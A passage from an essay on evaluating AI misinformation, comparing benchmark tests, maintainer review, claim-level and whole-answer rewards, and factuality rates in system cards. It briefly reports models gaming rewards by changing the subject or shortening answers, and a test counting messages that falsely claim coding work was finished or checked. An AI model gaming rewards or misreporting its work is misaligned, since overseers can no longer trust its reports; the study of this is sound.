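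OpenAI chose these tasks because its model often failed them, so the 59.4% isn't a rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that let incomplete work pass.

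Small tasks have the same problem. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the tasks are short Python functions with a median description of 41 words, which often doesn't determine what the hidden tests require. Adding tests won't necessarily help, because new tests can reject valid alternatives as well as catch missed faults, as Wu and colleagues point out. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants benchmarks to publish the hidden requirements that their tests assume. An evaluator with that list could tell readers what "passes" means before asking for their credences.

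### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers apply a different standard from its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing where they came from. They approved only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. After this adjustment, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

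Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others were merely badly written. "A maintainer would accept it" is therefore a different state from "it works". A user who will run the program once may need only code that works, while a team that has to maintain the code for years needs code a maintainer would accept. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback, so the size of the gap may have changed.

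METR also had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests. They found valid patches for only one of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely.

### How wrong labels affect the measure

Suppose 100 readers each receive a different program, and all of them become more confident that their program works. Half of the programs pass the hidden tests, but the tests give the wrong verdict on 30 of the 100.

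| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Fails the tests | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

An evaluator who relies on the tests will report 50 cases of misinformation when there are 60. Her total is off by only 10, but 30 of her verdicts are wrong, because she clears 20 answers that misinformed their readers and faults 10 that informed them.

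In general, let *w* be the share of all programs that are wrong but pass, and *r* the share that are right but fail. If every reader becomes more confident, the reported rate of misinformation is too low by *w* − *r*, and the share of reversed verdicts is *w* + *r*. Here *w* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.1. If both were 0.2, the reported rate would be correct, but 40% of the verdicts would be reversed. So an accurate overall rate isn't enough for an evaluator who wants to train a model on individual verdicts or find out which answers misled people.

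The audit by Yao and colleagues gives an estimate of *w*. On SWE-bench Pro, 751 of 1,462 attempts passed, and their stricter tests rejected 219 of those. If a reader of each patch had become more confident in it, 711 cases (49%) would count as misinformation under the benchmark's own tests, and 930 (64%) under the stricter tests. But this correction sets *r* to zero, because Yao and colleagues didn't re-examine the attempts that had failed. OpenAI's audit suggests that *r* is above zero on this benchmark, but it counts flawed tasks instead of correct programs that failed, so it doesn't give a value for *r*.

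### Tasks without tests

For most requests, nobody has written a test that a computer can run. Experts can grade the result instead. In GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, specialists write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

Experts make mistakes too, or at least disagree. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. If an evaluator treated each of those decisions as the truth, readers who had grown more confident in the rejected patches would count as misinformed. Dividing by the 68% that maintainers accepted, as METR did, corrects an average but doesn't show which rejections were mistakes. Having several experts grade each answer would help identify them.

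The evaluator can also wait and see what happens, but then has to decide how long to wait. If a driver's alternator has failed, a jump-start may get her home, but the battery will soon be flat again. Advice to jump-start the car succeeds if the state is "the car starts today" and fails if it is "the car starts every morning this month".

Outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose a treatment works for 60% of patients, and an answer raises each reader's credence that it will work for her from 0.5 to 0.6. The new credence is right, but the treatment will fail for 40 readers in 100, and each of them will count as misinformed. The average logarithmic score over all 100 still improves by 0.02. When chance plays a large part, averages over many readers are much more informative than verdicts on single answers. The reader's actions matter too, since good instructions will fail if she connects the jump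 leads wrongly.

### When the outcome is a good guide

The case for this partition is strongest when the reader has a definite goal and somebody can check whether she reached it. It can be used to judge programs, which are neither true nor false. The evaluator doesn't have to decide how to split an answer into claims, and true statements that don't help with the task earn no credit. Unlike cells that group states by the reader's best act, these cells also depend on whether the answer works when she uses it.

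The main weakness of judging an answer by whether it does the job is that a false statement affects the verdict only if it affects the chosen outcome. Suppose a driver left her lights on overnight, and a model tells her that her alternator has failed and that a jump-start will get her moving. The car starts, so the answer has done its job, but she now believes she needs a new alternator. Her credence that the jump-start would work rose from 0.5 to 0.9, which improves her logarithmic score by 0.59. Her credence that the alternator has failed rose from 0.1 to 0.8, which worsens it by 1.50. An evaluator who checks only whether the car starts will count only the first change.

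Widening the goal to "the car runs and the driver buys no parts she doesn't need" would count the false diagnosis against the answer if the driver acted on it. A wider goal also works for a program that sorts photographs correctly but deletes the originals, provided somebody thinks to test for that. It doesn't help with a falsehood that never changes what the reader does. If the driver sells the car the next day without mentioning the alternator, every practical outcome may be fine, but she will still be wrong about why the car wouldn't start.

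## Comparing the verdicts and reporting how far they depend on the choice

The whole-answer partition, claim-by-claim scoring, a fact list and hidden tests can give different verdicts on the same short answer. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The answer contains the function and three claims about it: that it handles lists of any length, leaves the original list unchanged and runs in O(n log n) time (its running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the list). The last two claims are true, but the first is false because the function crashes when the list is empty.

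### One function, several verdicts

The programmer gives her credences about the model's function before and after reading the answer. The evaluator's fact list covers three things that matter for the programmer's survey data, including whether the function handles missing values. The function doesn't handle them and the answer never mentions them, but the programmer thinks such a thorough answer would have included a warning if there were a problem.

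The Brier scores below count one squared error for each question.

| What the evaluator checks | Reader's credence | Brier score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer: everything in it is correct (false) | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.16 to 0.72 | misinformation |
| Claims: any length (false), list unchanged (true), O(n log n) time (true) | 0.70 to 0.90, 0.50 to 0.95, 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.99 to 0.815 | passes |
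| Fact list: works on an empty list (false), works with missing values (false), list unchanged (true) | 0.75 to 0.92, 0.30 to 0.50, 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.10 | misinformation |
| Hidden tests with an empty list: it passes them all (false) | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.42 to 0.72 | misinformation |
| Hidden tests without an empty list: it passes them all (true) | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.12 to 0.02 | passes |

The logarithmic score gives the same verdict in every row.

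Claim-by-claim scoring passes the answer even though the first claim misled the programmer. Her squared error on that claim rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but each true claim reduced the total by about 0.25. The answer passes only because it includes a true claim about running time, which hardly matters for a list of a few hundred numbers. Without that claim, the total would have risen from 0.74 to 0.81 and the answer would have failed.

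The last two rows differ by a single test. A teacher who wants the median mark in her class will never have an empty list, so the shorter set of tests suits her. Someone running a website where strangers submit the lists needs the longer set. An evaluator can't choose between the verdicts by taking the majority across the rows, because she could change the majority by adding another set of tests.

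### Four other kinds of answer

Other answers divide the options differently. Suppose a trusting reader's credence in every claim rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and she also becomes more confident that the whole answer is correct and that acting on it will work. Each true claim then improves her logarithmic score by 0.59 and each false one worsens it by 1.61, so it takes three true claims to offset one false one. (The Brier score also requires three.) The table applies this to four answers:

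- A model correctly says which of two phones has the longer battery life, but supports this with an invented laboratory test and an invented result.
- A model gives four true facts about the phones and draws the wrong conclusion about which battery lasts longer.
- A model supplies a working program and makes three claims about how it works, two of them false.
- A model writes a history of a bridge containing 40 claims and gets an engineer's birthplace wrong.

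| Answer | Whole answer | Claims added up | Fact list | Does it do the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion, invented evidence | misinformation | misinformation: worse by 2.63 | misinformation if the list covers the laboratory test | passes: she buys the right phone |
| Wrong conclusion from true claims | misinformation | passes: better by 0.74 | misinformation if the list covers battery life | misinformation: she buys the wrong phone |
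| Working code, wrongly described | misinformation | misinformation: worse by 2.63 | misinformation if the list covers how the code works | passes: the code runs |
| Long answer, one trivial slip | misinformation | passes: better by 21.31 | passes unless the list gives the birthplace enough weight | passes: she learns the history she wanted |

The whole-answer partition treats the wrong birthplace the same as the wrong phone. In the first three rows, adding up the claims and checking whether the answer did the job give opposite verdicts, so neither method is always stricter. A shopper has good reason to prefer the last column, but a journalist who plans to quote the laboratory test needs a fact list that includes it.

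### Paying a model for whole answers or for claims

Developers face the same choice when they train a model to be accurate. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward for whole answers with one for individual claims. The first, a binary retrieval-augmented reward, is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The second uses VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims from an answer and measures the share that documents support.

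The two rewards create different incentives. Suppose a model is certain of nine claims and thinks a tenth is 60% likely to be true. Including the tenth lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0.6 under a perfect binary check of the whole answer, but only from 1 to 0.96 if the reward is the share of true claims. The binary reward therefore discourages the doubtful claim ten times as strongly. But an answer with a definite error earns nothing, so removing one of two errors brings no benefit. The training method compares several answers to the same request, and if all of them contain an error, the binary reward gives them the same score even when some are better than others.

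Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two sizes of the model Qwen3. The table shows results for the larger, Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Before | Binary reward | VeriScore reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in biographies | 76.2% | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| Incorrect claims in WildHallucination, another set of long answers | 47.6% | 29.2% | 29.5% |
| Average for long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| Average share of short answers that were incorrect | 60.6% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
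| AlpacaEval, where a model judges the quality of replies | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Average of ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval | 61.6 | 62.2 | 59.6 |

The binary reward did slightly better on long answers, and almost all of its lead came from the biographies. Its advantage in quality was much larger. Training with it cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The average biography still had five incorrect claims, so many would probably fail a strict whole-answer test even after training on a whole-answer reward.

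The paper gives two baselines for hallucination in long answers. Its introduction reports a fall from 76.2 to 45.8, which covers only biographies, while its results section reports a fall from 61.9 to 37.5, which averages both sets. The abstract's 39.3% reduction is the relative change in that average, allowing for rounding. The abstract also reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on two sets of short questions, but those figures are percentage points. On the first set, PopQA, incorrect answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, a relative reduction of 62%.

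The short answers also show how merging cells can affect training. A short answer can be correct, incorrect or "I don't know", and the binary reward gives the same score to a correct answer and "I don't know". After training with this reward, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions. Its share of correct answers fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%, while its share of incorrect answers fell much more.

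### What else differed between the rewards

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging whole answers, because the two rewards also used different checks. For the binary reward, the checking model looked for contradictions between the whole answer and eight passages. For VeriScore, it looked for support for each claim in four shorter passages. A true claim that the passages don't mention therefore lowers the VeriScore reward but not the binary one.

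Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three other rewards. The first was 1 if VeriScore reached 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so an answer could get full reward with half of its claims unsupported. The second was the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict. The third kept the whole-answer check but used a rating from 0 to 10. All three gave a worse balance between accuracy and quality than the binary reward, whose success the researchers attribute to judging the answer as a whole and giving a yes-or-no result. The third variant's result supports the yes-or-no part of that explanation. But none of the variants required every extracted claim to be supported, which would have been the most direct way to separate the effect of the partition from that of the check.

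The claim-level reward may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, who developed the VeriScore reward, found that a model rewarded only for precision gives short answers or changes the subject. In one early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To prevent this, they add two terms to the share of supported claims. If an answer makes *T* claims and documents support *F* of them, its reward is

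*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *F*) + μ*B*,

where *B* is 1 if a model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ are weights. With this reward, incorrect claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average across six sets of questions, the answers contained 23% more supported claims, and their overall helpfulness didn't suffer. Chen, Asai and colleagues seem to have used only the share of supported claims, which could explain much of the drop in AlpacaEval.

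The binary reward can also be gamed. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model learned to write very short answers.

### A second study finds little difference

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with each reward as baselines for their own method. Their claim-level reward included the terms for detail and relevance. They scored answers by precision and by F1, which combines precision with a measure of how many supported claims an answer contains. Each figure below is an average over five question sets, and higher is better.

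| Model | F1: before | Claim-level reward | Binary reward | Precision: before | Claim-level reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 | 55.09 | 55.51 | 54.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 | 60.24 | 60.30 | 62.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 | 62.72 | 64.94 | 63.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 | 59.47 | 60.08 | 56.39 | 54.43 | 54.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 | 62.90 | 63.02 | 62.61 |

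F1 differs by at most 0.7 points between the two rewards and is higher with the binary reward for three of the five models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the binary reward is slightly ahead on F1 but slightly behind on precision. For Llama-3.2-3B, whether training improved the model depends on the measure. Both rewards raised F1 by about four points because the model made more correct claims, but they also raised the share of its claims that were unsupported.

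The two studies disagree more about how much training helps than about which reward is better. On biographies by Qwen3-8B, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the binary reward raised precision from 23.8% to 54.2%. Luo and colleagues found that it lowered precision slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%. They used a different model to check the claims, and they had less reason to tune rewards that served only as baselines. On this evidence, I wouldn't conclude that training on whole answers is generally better than training on claims.

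### Error rates per claim and per response

Several of OpenAI's system cards, which report safety tests of its models, give error rates at both levels. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers four models.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
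| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The ranking of the older models o3 and GPT-4o depends on the measure. GPT-4o has the higher error rate per claim, but o3 more often gives a response with a major error. Length may be part of the reason, because o3 made about 8.8 claims per response and GPT-4o about 7.8. The gaps on both error measures are small enough that chance could also explain them.

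The second column counts only major errors, so it isn't the failure rate of a strict whole-answer partition. At about 7.5 claims per response, gpt-5-thinking would make at least one error in 29% of its responses if its errors were independent. The chart gives 4.8%, so either most of its errors were minor or several often occurred in the same response.

An evaluator can't convert an error rate per claim into one per response by a fixed rule. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 gives GPT-5 Thinking an error rate of 1.1% per claim and 7.3% per response. The rate per claim is about a quarter of that in the earlier chart, while the rate per response is about 50% higher. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the model between the two cards. In the later card, the models rank in the same order on both measures, with GPT-5.2 Thinking best at 0.8% per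 claim and 5.8% per response.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) again reports error rates per claim and per response, but its rate per response counts any factual error. OpenAI tested the models on conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations where users had reported errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. A 60% reduction per claim need not mean a 60% reduction per response. If a response makes ten independent claims and the error rate per claim falls from 10% to 4%, the share of responses with an error falls from 65% to 34%, a 49% reduction.

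OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, measures in its section on hallucinations how often the model makes any error in conversations where users had reported one, and how often it repeats the reported error. The section gives no rate per claim. The second measure works like a fact list with one entry, chosen by a user who cared about the answer. A model could do well on it while making new mistakes, which the first measure would count.

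The same card includes a test that counts final messages that mislead the user about coding work, for example by falsely claiming that the model has finished or checked something. On tasks chosen to provoke this, GPT-5.6 Sol misled users four times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting, a difference that tests of the code alone wouldn't reveal.

None of these error rates takes account of a reader's credence, so they aren't yet rates of misinformation.

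### Testing how much the partition matters

An evaluator can find out how far her results depend on her list of states by scoring the same answers again with other lists. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the main partition to suit what the reader wants to know or do.
2. Write it down before seeing any answers, along with one finer and one coarser partition.
3. Score every answer under all three.
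4. Report the share of verdicts that change when the finer or the coarser partition replaces the main one.
5. Compare the model's answers from before and after RLHF, and check whether misinformation rises or falls under all three.

The main partition needs at least three cells. If it has two, the only coarser partition has a single cell, under which nothing can count as misinformation. For requests like the one for a median function, the main cells might be "works on every valid input", "fails only on rare inputs" and "fails on ordinary inputs". The coarser partition merges the first two. The finer partition splits each of the three main cells by whether the model's explanation of the code is accurate, giving six cells.

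The median function belongs in the second cell because it fails only on rare inputs. If a reader becomes more confident that it works on every input and less confident that it fails only on rare ones, she is misinformed under the main partition, as measured by the logarithmic score. Under the coarser partition, she is better informed if she has also become more confident that the function works on ordinary inputs.

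The evaluator should split cells along a distinction that some reader would care about, since an irrelevant one, such as the result of a distant coin toss, can make almost any answer fail. Sometimes the useful distinction is whether the model answered. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on short factual questions. o4-mini was right 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so o4-mini looks slightly better if the only cells are "correct" and "not correct". With a separate cell for declining to answer, the evaluator can also see that o4-mini was wrong 75% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%, because gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer more than half of the questions.

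The evaluator should collect readers' credences once, for the cells of the finest partition, and add them up to get the credences for coarser partitions, so that differences between forms don't affect the comparison. The evaluator should also use the same test and score throughout.

Here is an invented result for 1,000 coding answers written before RLHF and 1,000 written after it, judged by the logarithmic score.

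| Partition | Misinformation before RLHF | Misinformation after RLHF | Change | Verdicts that differ from the main partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser, two cells | 14% | 11% | down 3 points | 190 of 2,000 (9.5%) |
| Main, three cells | 18% | 22% | up 4 points | – |
| Finer, six cells | 24% | 37% | up 13 points | 250 of 2,000 (12.5%) |

Fewer than one verdict in seven changes under either alternative, but the coarser partition reverses the trend. Under that partition, which considers only whether the code works on ordinary inputs, the model misleads readers less often after RLHF. Under the main partition, which also counts rare failures, it misleads them more often. The increase is larger still under the finer partition, which also counts inaccurate explanations. Rather than report only that RLHF increased misinformation by four points, the evaluator should say that it increased under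 the main and finer partitions but decreased under the coarser one, and name the distinctions responsible.

Changes of verdict in opposite directions cancel in the totals, as grading mistakes do, so the evaluator has to compare individual answers to find the share of verdicts that changed. With 100 answers in each group instead of 1,000, chance alone could easily produce rises or falls of three or four points, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether the trend had really reversed.

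The procedure doesn't cover every alternative. With a fact list about missing values and a set of hidden tests, it may be that neither is finer than the other, so a verdict that changes between them may only show that they measure different things. An evaluator can still report both results and say which reader each is meant for. If the trend after RLHF is upward for people who run the code and downward for people who read the explanation, a single average would hide what each group needs to know.
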